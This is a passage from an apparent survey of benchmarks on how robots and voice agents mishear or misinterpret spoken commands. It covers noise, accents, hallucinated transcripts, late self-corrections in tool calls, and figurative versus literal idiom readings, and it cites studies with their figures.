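A high success rate doesn't show that a robot understands its instructions. *ManipScope* warns that one correct choice doesn't prove that the instruction determined it. If only one valve is within reach, a robot can open the right one without using the instruction. Testers can check for this by changing the words and keeping the scene the same, as some do with LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks.

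Success rates can also leave out errors that people correct. In *HandProxy* (2025), people controlled a virtual hand by speaking and completed 100% of their tasks, although the system got 64 of their 781 commands wrong. They mostly rephrased the command and tried again, which is fine with a virtual hand, but a wrong first attempt with a real valve may cause damage.

A further measure looks directly at the dangerous kind of failure, the rate of wrong actions taken without asking:

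wrong actions carried out without checking / all commands

Suppose two robots each succeed on 90 of 100 commands. One asks for help with the remaining ten, while the other acts on wrong guesses. Both have a task success rate of 90%, but their rates of unchecked wrong actions are 0% and 10%. A robot could achieve 0% by asking about every command or never moving, so the figure means little unless testers also report how often the robot asks needlessly. Like the other measures, it doesn't reflect how serious an error is, so a spilled glass of water counts the same as a scalded hand.

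### From error to harm

Estimating danger takes several of these measures together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a factory give its robots 1,000 commands a day. The robots misinterpret 4% of them, carry out 25% of those misinterpretations unchecked, and 2% of those actions are dangerous:

1,000 × 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.2

That makes 40 misinterpretations a day, ten unchecked wrong actions, and one dangerous action every five days.

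| Factor | Invented value | What can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per day | 1,000 | Logs from machines in use |
| Share misinterpreted | 4% | Tests of recorded speech, idioms and tone, if they score the interpretation |
| Share of those carried out unchecked | 25% | Experiments with people and robots, and trials of safeguards |
| Share of those that are dangerous | 2% | No standard test |

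The table omits word error rate (WER) because it counts only transcription errors, and a robot can misinterpret a perfect transcript. Even a good test of interpretation accurately predicts how often a robot will misunderstand people in the factory only if its sentences resemble what they say. For example, a robot that misinterprets half of all idioms will make none of those errors with people who never use them.

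The last factor, the share of unchecked wrong actions that are dangerous, is the hardest to measure because it depends on the place, what the robot is holding and who is nearby. A simulator can count collisions, but only with what its designers included. Accident reports describe real harm but rarely record how many commands went well. This uncertainty greatly affects the estimate for the factory, which would have a dangerous action every 100 days if the share were 0.1% and every two days if it were 5%.

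Multiplying figures from separate tests can also give the wrong answer. A factory may be loudest when it is busiest, so recognition errors could be most common when the most people are within reach of a robot. Figures from a quiet laboratory would then understate the danger. The calculation also covers only actions that the robots take, so it leaves out failures to act, such as when a moving robot fails to hear "stop".

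### Problems with the tests

Many tests use synthetic voices because recording people is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues, Jung and Choi, and Jain and colleagues all used them. Jain and colleagues included no background noise. Jung and Choi added noise afterwards, but this is only a partial fix because people raise their voices and change how they speak when a drill is running, and a synthetic voice recorded in silence doesn't reflect that.

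Sentences read aloud are also easier for recognisers than everyday speech. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) found this, as its researchers had expected. Someone reading "put the cup next to the plate" from a card won't change the request halfway through, as someone speaking freely might.

A model's training data may also have included the test, so a good score could reflect memorization. Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They use several collections of speech, so that a suspiciously good result on one stands out, and include some whose licences forbid commercial use. The problem is worse with idioms, because the training data could contain many explanations of "kick the bucket" even if it doesn't include the test itself.

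Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they reveal part of the answer. Asking a model whether "knock it off" means "stop" or "push it off the shelf" reveals that the phrase has two readings, while a robot given the command gets no list of options. Random guessing also scores 25% on average when there are four options, and the order of the options can change the results.

Robot experiments often involve very few trials, since someone has to put everything back each time. *LLM4Robot-Bench* gives each task three trials. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) lists an 80% success rate based on four successes in five trials. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 38% to 96%, by a standard calculation (the Wilson interval). In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a voice-controlled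 robot arm recognised 97.9% of commands, but only three people spoke them.

Rare dangers take far more trials to detect. If a robot does something dangerous with probability p on each command, the chance of seeing no dangerous action in n commands is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester needs about 3/p commands to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The invented factory has one dangerous action per 5,000 commands, so a tester would need about 15,000. After twenty trials with no dangerous action, the danger rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

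Making many comparisons creates the opposite problem, because some differences will look real by chance. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Holm correction, which Wang and colleagues used, limits this risk. With 20 comparisons, the strongest result is tested at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19, and so on until one fails.

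Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards from different areas of AI. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the model with the better average had only a negligible lead, won on too few tasks, or would have lost its place if a few datasets had been left out.

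## Tests of speech recognisers and voice agents on recorded speech

With recorded speech, testers can play the same words to dozens of recognisers and change one condition at a time. On the usual English test recordings, which come mostly from audiobooks, talks and meetings, the best recognisers make about one error for every twenty words. The leader in the public comparison by Srivastav and colleagues had an average word error rate (WER) of 5.4% in March 2026. But people giving orders to robots may be across the room, talking over an extractor fan, laughing or changing their minds, and recognisers do much worse on some such speech.

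### Distance and noise

A phone's microphone is usually close to the speaker's mouth, while a robot's may be several metres away. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this distance matters. Fifteen people, thirteen of them non-native speakers, each read 80 English sentences in a room that absorbs echoes. One listener removed about a quarter of the recordings because of slips, missing words or audible defects, which left 889.

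Software calculated how these recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms, including living rooms, classrooms and restaurants, with the speaker about four metres from the microphone on average. For each position it worked out the room impulse response, which is the trail of echoes that the microphone would pick up after a single click. Speech behaves like a rapid series of clicks of varying strength, each with its own trail, and adding up the trails gives the sound that reaches the microphone. Mathematicians call this operation convolution and write it as ∗. The full signal is

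y = (h₀ ∗ s) + (h₁ ∗ n₁) + (h₂ ∗ n₂) + d

where s is the speech, n₁ and n₂ are background sounds (some recordings have only one), each h is the impulse response from one source to the microphone, and d is the device's own electronic noise.

The researchers then measured the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of each result, counting only the moments when the person was talking:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the speech / energy of everything else)

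At 0 decibels, the speech and the background are equally strong. Every extra 10 decibels multiplies the speech's energy relative to the background by ten. The test's "high" band starts at 14 decibels, where the speech has 25 times the energy of the background. The "mid" band runs from 8 to 12 decibels and the "low" band from −2 to 6. The researchers discarded recordings that fell between bands.

There are nine conditions. One is the clean close-up speech, and six pair each of the three noise bands with a talker who either stands still or moves. The last two use a real office, one with echoes the team measured there and the other with simulated echoes.

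| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close up, no echo or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Still talker, little noise | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Still talker, moderate noise | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Still talker, heavy noise | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |
| Moving talker, little noise | 11.5% | 8.2% | 16.8% |
| Moving talker, moderate noise | 23.2% | 15.3% | 32.3% |
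| Moving talker, heavy noise | 43.5% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Office, measured echoes | 29.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| Office, simulated echoes | 27.7% | 18.6% | 42.6% |

These figures cover the 15 leading systems out of 24, so the average for all of them would be higher.

If errors fell on words at random, the chance of a recogniser getting all five words of "turn off the left burner" right would be roughly (1 − WER)⁵, which is 80% close up, 59% with little noise, 32% with moderate noise and 7% with heavy noise. Real errors tend to cluster, so more orders than this would be transcribed correctly. A robot can also usually do without "the", but it needs "left" to identify the burner.

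On clean speech recorded close to the microphone, the 15 systems' error rates were within two percentage points of each other, so a clean-speech test gives a robot builder little basis for choosing between them. In heavy noise, the worst system made twice as many errors as the best. Compressed recognisers, which engineers have shrunk to run on modest hardware, did about as well as the others on clean speech but worst in heavy noise. This is a problem for robots that have to run their recogniser on a small onboard computer. Larger systems handled noise better but were slower, and on the test's hardware those built around language models couldn't process speech as fast as it was spoken.

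The word error rate was higher when the talker moved, by 1.3 percentage points in light noise, 2.7 in moderate noise and 2.2 in heavy noise. Saini and colleagues had expected the effect of movement to keep growing with the noise. They suggest that heavy noise already causes most of the errors and masks the effect of movement, but they didn't test this explanation. They also call the moving conditions provisional, because the still and moving recordings don't match one to one.

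The test is easier than real use in some respects, because the sentences are read aloud and the listener removed the ones with hesitations and slips. It may be too hard in another respect, because it gives recognisers the sound from a single microphone, while a robot with several can combine them to favour sound from the speaker's direction. The test leaves out recognisers that companies offer only as an online service, since scoring them would mean sending the secret test recordings to those companies.

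Most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which sells room simulation software, and they conclude that simulated rooms can stand in for real ones. The office recordings support this on average, with a typical difference of 1.7 points between real and simulated echoes. But all the recordings come from one office in three conditions (bare brick, furnished, and with sound-absorbing panels), and for some weaker systems the difference reached 12.7 points.

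### A robot's own noise

None of these recordings includes a robot, and robots are noisy. *FFASR* uses stationary microphones 1 to 2.3 metres above the floor, like those of a smart speaker on a table or wall. *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition via Annotation-Free Adaptation and Pretrained-Model Transfer* (2026) describes the noise that robots make. A drone's motors and propellers make a persistent sound with strong tones. Wheeled robots and robot arms make noise with their motors, fans and gears. A walking robot also makes a brief thud at every step, and the thud changes with the floor, so a noise filter tuned on laboratory concrete may work badly on floorboards.

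In a small test on a physical robot, movement and background noise had almost no effect on speech recognition. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes a conversation system made for the 2025 World Expo in Osaka and run on a robot called Teleco. In a laboratory, one person spoke to the robot from about a metre away. The recogniser got 6.7% of the characters wrong when the robot stood still, the same when it kept turning back and forth, and 7.2% when loudspeakers played background noise. With a hand-held microphone and no robot, it got 7.9% wrong.

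The hand-held microphone gave the worst result when it should have given the best, which suggests that these differences are mostly due to chance. Because the test had only one speaker, it shows at most that this robot's turning motors don't ruin recognition at conversational distance. It provides little evidence of how well recognition would work on a drone or a walking robot, or for someone calling from another room. Crowds at the Expo would have been a harder test, but the team didn't collect data there because of privacy concerns.

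### Accent, dialect and age

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Error rates have fallen since then, but gaps remain. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) had 156 people with 14 accents act out unscripted calls between customers and agents. They collected 129 hours of speech, mostly in quiet homes, and professionals transcribed it without help from a recogniser. The table gives the average for 12 freely available recognisers and the result for the one that did best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B.

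| Accent | Average WER, 12 systems | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General US | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern US | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Irish | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Canadian | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| South African | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Welsh | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Mexican | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
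| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

All 12 systems made more errors on African American Vernacular English than on General US English, 1.4 times as many on average. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found 1.8 times as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because Beck and colleagues grouped people by dialect rather than race and used different recordings. The newer figure for African American Vernacular English comes from only ten people, nine of them women. With ten to sixteen speakers per accent, a difference of about a point between neighbouring rows could be due to a few unusually clear or hurried voices.

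A newer version of a recogniser can be less accurate for some accents. Between versions 2 and 3 of OpenAI's Whisper Large, the word error rate fell from 33.0% to 11.9% on Indian English, but rose from 16.2% to 19.1% on South African English and from 14.3% to 18.4% on Mexican-accented English. A software update could therefore make a household robot less reliable for some owners even if it helps others.

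How software cuts up a recording can affect the error rate more than the speaker's accent does. When people made the cuts, Whisper Large v3 had an average WER of 10.7%. This rose to 15.0% with a common automatic cutting tool, and to 42.9% when the calls were cut into 30-second pieces. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% whatever the method. In a robot, the end-pointer does this cutting, so a poor one can cause even a good recogniser to make more errors.

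A second test, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), covered more recognisers, including commercial ones, but used a much smaller amount of accented speech. It ran 40 systems on about an hour of clips from online videos, with 23 accents. The ten best systems had WERs of 4.4% to 7.0% on native English and 6.6% to 13.0% on English from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people speak it as a second language. The researchers argue that comparing native with non-native speakers is more informative for developers than comparing regional accents. The Scottish result above is a reason not to rely on that comparison alone, since recognisers did about as badly with Scottish speakers as with Indian ones.

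Both tests come from companies that sell voice technology, AppTek and Hume AI, which stand to gain if customers lose faith in the usual public tests. The accent results don't promote either company's own recogniser, though AppTek included its own cutting tool. Hume's transcripts may also be biased because its reviewers corrected drafts written by recognition software. Any error they missed would stay in the answer key and favour systems that make the same mistake.

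Neither set of results shows how well recognisers handle children's speech. AppTek's speakers were all adults, and the oldest age group ended at 70. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) tested four recognisers with human-robot interaction in mind, using eight public collections that include speech from different age groups and from people with speech impairments. Systems with similar scores on standard tests differed considerably on these collections, both in accuracy and in how often they invented text. Standard scores may therefore be a poor guide when choosing a recogniser for a toy robot or a care home, where the speakers may differ most from those in standard tests.

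### Excitement, background voices and conversation

Ayllon and colleagues also collected clips of emotional speech, speech over background sound, and ordinary conversation. The ten best recognisers all had higher word error rates on happy, excited speech than on angry or frightened speech, by 3.3 to 5.1 percentage points. ElevenLabs Scribe, the most accurate overall, had a rate of 7.8% on happy, excited speech and 4.2% on angry or frightened speech. The researchers suggest that speech through laughter may differ more from the neutral voices in training data. The result is mildly reassuring for frightened commands, but the clips came from online videos and included no one shouting at a distant robot.

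Background music caused few problems. The top ten systems had word error rates of 2.6% to 4.0% with music, and 12.5% to 19.5% with noise such as traffic, crowds and restaurant chatter. The difference was largest for the recogniser CrisperWhisper, which went from 7.3% with music to 57.2% with noise. Chatter is especially difficult because it is also speech. A filter that removes non-speech sounds will leave it in, and the robot may then combine one person's order with a word from someone else's conversation.

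The ranking was different for conversational speech. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B came first with a WER of 6.5%, followed by Google's Chirp 3 with 7.1% and Scribe with 7.3%, while the worst system had 31.5%. Ayllon and colleagues think that recognisers with a built-in language model do well here because they can use context to handle hesitations and self-corrections. This clearly helps with transcripts, but whether it helps with commands depends on what the recogniser leaves out or changes.

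### Words nobody said

Some recognisers write whole sentences when nobody has spoken. In silence or heavy noise, the sound contains little that could guide the choice of the next token, and the formula from the first section comes close to

P(next token | tokens so far, sound) ≈ P(next token | tokens so far)

The recogniser then continues from the text it has already produced, much as a language model would. The output can be fluent, because common phrases are the most probable. It can also be repetitive, because each repetition makes the next more likely.

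For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues ran recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, through OpenAI's Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence that nobody had mentioned. Whisper invented text more often for people who paused a lot.

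The problem hasn't gone away, at least in small models. In heavy noise in *FFASR*, the two smallest versions of Whisper had WERs of 117% and 137%, although both score below 10% on clean speech. A WER can pass 100% because invented words count as errors, but the total is divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "stop" and the recogniser writes "stop the car and get out", it has added five words to a one-word command, so the WER is 500%. Saini and colleagues read the transcripts and found repeated phrases and made-up sentences where the audio held only noise or very quiet speech.

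Ayllon and colleagues checked whether speech recognisers had memorised public tests. They silenced names and numbers in well-known test recordings and looked for systems that wrote the missing words anyway, or that reproduced known mistakes in the official transcripts. Most of the 11 systems, including several near the top of the leaderboard, failed at least one of the study's four tests. A robot won't hear those recordings at work, so it won't produce those words. But some of the low error rates on public tests must partly reflect memory, and they overstate how well the same systems will do with a new speaker.

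For a robot, an invented sentence can be worse than a missing one. If noise wipes out the last two words of "turn off the left burner", the robot can detect that the command is incomplete. But if the recogniser transcribes the noise of an extractor fan as "turn on the left burner", the robot receives a complete command and could turn on the burner. The tests don't show how often invented sentences are commands, which probably depends on what phrases the recogniser has learned to treat as likely.

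### From words to software actions

A voice agent is software that carries out spoken requests by calling other software, for instance to book a flight or change a payment. It is a useful stand-in for a robot because testers can check exactly what it did, and a wrong call in a test does no damage. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 100 recordings of people making such requests. The 12 speakers got a description of the situation and phrased the request themselves, speaking mostly into the built-in microphones of everyday devices.

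The researchers labelled five kinds of disfluency:

- Fillers, such as "um".
- Pauses in the middle of a request.
- Hesitations, which combine fillers with repeated words.
- False starts, in which the speaker drops one request and makes another.
- Self-corrections, in which the speaker keeps the request but changes a detail.

An agent passed only if it made exactly the expected calls with every detail right. Five of the agents work directly from the audio, while the sixth passes Whisper's transcript to the language model GPT-4o.

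| Agent | All | Filler | Pause | Hesitation | False start | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 62% | 56% | 70% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 59% | 50% | 60% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 62% | 44% | 60% | 42% | 47% |
| Cascade | 45% | 45% | 44% | 60% | 50% | 18% |
| Grok | 43% | 48% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 29% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 41% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 35% |

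The scores in each column come from few recordings. The paper mentions 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but the scores in that column exactly match 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3 passes out of 17. Ten out of 17 is consistent with a true rate from 36% to 78%, and three out of 17 with 6% to 41%. The gap between first and last is probably real, but the order in between could easily change with different speakers.

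The scores also don't measure how much each disfluency lowers performance, because nobody recorded the same requests without it. The subject of the request made a bigger difference than any of the five disfluencies. GPT-Realtime passed 96% of the financial tasks but only 31% of the housing tasks, which involve searching for flats that meet several conditions. Agents can fail on fluent speech too. When someone clearly asked to convert 1,000 dollars to euros, Ultravox converted them to Nigerian naira, and the cascade converted dollars to dollars.

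The scoring is also lenient, because the language model that marks the details accepts any number within 5% of the correct one. An error that size may be harmless in a price limit, but a robot gripper that closes 5% too far can crack a glass.

### Corrections that come too late

Self-corrections cause wrong calls mainly when the agent acts on the first version, or finishes transcribing it, before receiving the second. One speaker asked for flights to Rome on June 1, then changed the city to Milan and the date to June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.3 seconds before the speaker finished. The cascade also searched for Rome, although it made its first call almost two seconds after the speaker stopped. Lin and colleagues attribute this to Whisper, which ended its transcript before the correction, so GPT-4o never received the word "Milan". GPT-Realtime waited 2.6 seconds after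 the end of the request and got both changes right.

On this account, corrections are dangerous when they follow a command that already sounds finished. "Turn off the left burner" is a complete order, and a robot could have begun to act before it hears "no, the right one". In "turn off the le– the right burner", the speaker breaks off before completing the first order, so a system has less reason to act on it. The study doesn't separate these two kinds of correction, so this remains a prediction.

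Grok made early calls in 42% of cases, Ultravox in 23%, the two Gemini versions in 17% to 18%, and GPT-Realtime in 11%. An early flight search for the wrong city does no harm if the agent then runs another for the right city, although the test would still mark it as a failure because it allows no extra calls. Acting early is riskier for a robot that starts to move.

Waiting longer would catch more corrections but make the machine slower. Gemini Live 3.1 took an average of 4.3 seconds to answer, GPT-Realtime 6.9 and the cascade 10.1. Ten seconds is too long to wait for a lamp to turn on. A robot could instead plan early and wait only before the first step it can't undo.

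Speaking too early is a separate problem. Ultravox talked over people in 48% of its turns, compared with 14% for GPT-Realtime. In the Milan example, it identified the right city but interrupted the speaker to promise to update a passport number. Such an interruption can make a person lose track of the correction they were about to give.

Gemini Live 3.1 sometimes had the opposite problem. It gave no spoken answer to 22 of the 100 requests, but it made software calls in 86% of those cases. A person who gets no answer will probably assume that the machine didn't hear the request, and will repeat it. If a robot had silently started on the first request, it might do the job twice, or do the wrong job with nobody watching. The test used the versions of these agents available in early 2026. Companies have since released newer ones, such as GPT-Realtime-2, so the scores will go out of date sooner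 than the pattern of errors.

### Right action, wrong details

VoiceAgentBench, by Jain and colleagues, is much larger, with more than 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. The voices are synthetic, so there are no disfluencies, and each system receives the finished recording, so there is no live timing. The test compares three models that work directly from audio with three cascades that use Whisper. The scores are averages over the English tasks.

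| System | Right tool | Valid call | Right details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 81% | 61% |
| Whisper + Gemma 3 27B | 94% | 82% | 59% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B (direct) | 87% | 71% | 58% |
| Whisper + Qwen3 8B | 86% | 74% | 56% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (direct, no dialogue tasks) | 63% | 25% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (direct) | 83% | 2% | 2% |

Qwen2.5-Omni usually picked the right tool but almost never wrote the call in a valid format. Its failures are mostly non-understandings, since software can reject a malformed call. Llama's remaining errors are harder to catch because, in about a fifth of cases, it wrote a valid call to the right tool but got a detail wrong.

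Cascades led in this test, while the cascade in Lin and colleagues' test did worse than the best direct model. The two results don't really conflict, because every voice in this test was fluent and every recording complete, so a cascade's weakness with late corrections couldn't show up. The language models in the two leading cascades were also four to ten times as large as the direct models. In English, Kimi-Audio performed about as well as the cascade of similar size, which used Qwen3 8B. So the evidence doesn't settle whether a robot should transcribe speech before interpreting it, and the answer may depend on how fluently its users talk.

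Requests that needed several calls in the right order were the hardest. To book a cab, for example, the agent has to look up where the person is and then use that location in the booking. The best system got all the details right in only 15% of these English tasks. Household chores have the same structure, since a robot has to find the pan before it can move it. But the test had only 80 of these multi-step requests in English, and the three types of task (cabs, food orders and payments) have little to do with robotics.

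The language of a request affected whether the systems refused it, as well as whether they understood it. Kimi-Audio refused 52% of harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, in English and 3% in the Indian languages. The cascade with Gemma refused 60% in English and 38% in the Indian languages. A developer who tests a robot's refusals only in English could miss this difference.

Recognition errors in the Indian languages also led a language model, Gemma, to get requests wrong. When Jain and colleagues gave it correct transcripts of simple requests in Bengali, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, it got the details right in 80% of them. With Whisper's transcripts, that fell to 41%. A recogniser built for Indian languages raised it to 63%. Much of the loss therefore came from the choice of recogniser.

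Transcription errors affected the form of the calls much less. Gemma wrote a valid call to the right tool for 86% of the requests when it worked from Whisper's transcripts, compared with 94% when the transcripts were correct. The share of requests that led to a valid call with a wrong detail rose from about 15% to about 45%, so most of the added errors were misunderstandings.

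## Tests of idiom understanding

Researchers used to find that dialogue systems handled figurative language poorly. In *Investigating Robustness of Dialog Models to Popular Figurative Language Constructs*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2021) tested several systems on two collections of conversations. Some gave much worse replies when the conversation contained figurative language. As a simple remedy, the researchers proposed replacing each figurative phrase with a plain one before the system received it, so that "kill the lights" would become "turn off the lights".

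The strongest language models can now correctly interpret most common idioms, at least in widely written languages. They more often mistake a literal phrase for an idiom than take an idiom literally. The 2021 remedy could make this worse, for example by changing "pull the plug" to "put a stop to it" when someone wants a robot to drain a bath.

### Figurative and literal uses in 18 languages

The clearest evidence for this change comes from MIDI, a test covering 18 languages and dialects, from Chinese and Russian to Yoruba and several kinds of Arabic. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) gave it to nine language models in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers collected 2,278 idioms and wrote a sentence using each one figuratively. About four-fifths of the idioms also make sense literally, and for those they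 wrote a second, literal sentence. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues and answer options, which the native speakers corrected. Its drafts in Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic were so poor that the speakers rewrote nearly everything.

For each question, the model reads a sentence or dialogue and chooses the meaning of a phrase in it from four answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. One Vietnamese sentence is about a man whose two girlfriends left him after finding out he was "catching fish with two hands". The right answer is that he was greedy and wanted several things at once. The wrong answers are that he caught two fish at the same time, that he was good at catching fish with both hands, and that he worked hard at many things. When a sentence uses a phrase literally, the literal meaning is the right answer.

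The table shows the five models with the best overall scores. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers removed the context and offered only the correct figurative and literal meanings.

| Model | Figurative uses (Chinese, Japanese, Russian) | Literal uses (same languages) | Figurative uses (all languages) | Literal uses (all languages) | Chose figurative with no context |
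|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 40.2% | 96.4% | 50.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 35.2% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 77.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96.9% | 43.8% | 84.7% | 52.1% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 87.5% | 42.3% | 76.3% | 45.7% | 66.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4% | 67.0% | 50.8% | 64.4% | 48.9% |

In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 recognised almost every figurative use, but on literal uses it scored only ten points above chance. This may be because GPT-5.2, like Gemini and Gemma, strongly favoured the figurative meaning before it was given any context (last column), and the context often did not change that.

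Mixtral, an older model, had no such leaning and did best on literal uses. Averaging its figurative and literal scores shows whether it was better at telling the two apart or just picked the literal answer more often. Across all the languages, Mixtral averages 58% and Gemini 74%, so Mixtral mostly made one kind of error less often and the other more often. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, though, Mixtral averages 73% and Gemini 69%, so a newer model with better overall scores can still be worse at identifying which meaning a speaker intended.

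More context helped a little. Averaged over all nine models and the three groups of languages, accuracy was 54% when the phrase appeared in a single sentence and 59% when it appeared in a dialogue.

Language models still have trouble interpreting idioms in languages with little written material online. Gemini got 80% of the Yoruba questions right, GPT-5.2 got 52%, and Gemma got 24%, which is no better than guessing. A robot that runs a small model on its own computer may be unable to interpret its owner's idioms at all.

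The smallest models' scores are hard to trust. On sentences in Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic, Llama-3.1 8B scored 28% in the main test and 79% in a later part of the same paper, although the researchers had not yet altered the model. The way they ran the test seems to have affected the scores more than the model's grasp of idioms did.

### Does the question cause the mistake?

Some of the errors on literal uses in MIDI could come from the wording of the question. MIDI asks what "kick the bucket" means even when someone in the sentence has just kicked a real bucket. The model is told to use the context, but the question is about the phrase rather than what the speaker meant. It sounds like a request for a dictionary entry, and the natural answer is "to die".

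To check that the questions were fair, Almheiri and colleagues tested native speakers in the same format on a random tenth of the idioms in nine of the languages. The speakers got 97% of the figurative uses and 89% of the literal ones right, while Gemini scored 95% and 59% on the same questions. People also found literal uses slightly harder, so the wording may be a little misleading, but it doesn't make the questions impossible to answer.

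The cleanest comparison is in Russian, where people got 98% of the literal uses right and Gemini got 30%. The Japanese questions are less reliable because the researchers wrote the answer options for the dialogues and reused them with the sentences, which the literal option doesn't always fit. Japanese speakers scored 100% with dialogues but 78% with sentences. Chinese was not among the nine languages, so there is no human score for one of the three languages in which GPT-5.2 did badly.

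Even the Russian result doesn't show that a robot would make the same mistake. On web pages that explain idioms, the question of what a phrase means is often followed by the figurative answer, so that wording may bias a language model toward the figurative reading more than it biases a person. It would be fairer to ask about the situation instead, for example whether the man in the story is still alive.

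MIDI also contains far more literal uses than ordinary conversation probably does. If a share q of the uses that a model meets are figurative, Gemini's accuracy in Chinese, Japanese and Russian would be about

q × 98.6% + (1 − q) × 40.2%

If 95% of the uses are figurative, as might be true of "kick the bucket" in everyday talk, this comes to 96%. If only 20% are, it comes to 52%. Robots may well be closer to the second case than chatbots are, because people talk to them about plugs, buckets and towels that are in the room.

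MIDI doesn't include English, the language most robots in this field take orders in. English could be easier because models have been trained on many literal uses of each phrase, or harder because they have also been trained on many explanations of its idioms.

### Tests in English

DICE, an English test, checks whether models use context to interpret idioms. In *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) argue that models may have done well on earlier tests by taking shortcuts, such as recognising the phrase and ignoring the rest of the sentence. DICE presents the same expressions in figurative and literal contexts, so a model that always gives the same answer can't do well. The researchers found that models often failed when they had to rely on the surrounding words. Almheiri and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that models handle idioms well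 in widely used languages, which is hard to reconcile with its subtitle, *How LLMs Fail to Grasp Context*.

Two of the same researchers helped to organise AdMIRe, a competition in which systems had to match idioms with pictures. *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2025) describes the main task, in which a system receives a sentence containing a phrase such as "bad apple" and ranks five pictures by how well they fit. Two pictures show the figurative meaning, two show the literal meaning, and one is unrelated. A random choice of top picture would be right 20% of the time.

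The three leading teams each put the right picture first for 14 of the 15 English test items, or 93%. Fifteen items are too few to estimate accuracy precisely, since 14 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 70% to 99%. A larger set of 100 items used each phrase in the sense that the main data had left out. The best team on this set, PALI-NLP, scored 83%, and another team fell from 87% to 48%.

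Pickard and colleagues also gave the larger set to 12 fluent English speakers, who ranked the pictures only for idioms they said they knew. They averaged 71%, the best person scored 86%, and their combined rankings scored 83%. The best system therefore matched the people. But people who know an idiom shouldn't get 29% of these questions wrong, so the score must partly reflect how clearly each picture shows the intended meaning.

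The teams' reports are more useful to robot builders than the ranking. Three teams found that their language models tended to treat phrases as idioms regardless of context, as in MIDI. PALI-NLP reduced this tendency by asking the model to write examples of the phrase used literally before showing it the sentence. This raised the share of sentences the model correctly labelled as figurative or literal from 91.4% to 98.6%. These percentages match 64 and 69 correct answers out of 70, the number of English training items, so the gain may amount to five sentences.

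Models that match text to images had the opposite bias, towards the literal meaning. Pickard and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from picture captions, and people rarely use idioms when describing a photograph. One team addressed the problem by rewriting figurative phrases before searching for a picture, so that "dirty money" became "illegal money". Their method is similar to the one Jhamtani and colleagues proposed, except that the team first checked whether the phrase was figurative.

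Many robots combine a language model with an image model. If someone tells such a robot to "throw in the towel", its language model might treat this as an instruction to give up while its image model finds a towel. Nobody in the competition tested a robot, so it is unknown how the two interpretations would combine.

The systems in AdMIRe date from early 2025, and companies have since replaced the strongest models in MIDI as well. Newer models may be less biased towards figurative meanings, but only a test that includes literal uses can show whether they are.

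### Tests that reward a figurative answer

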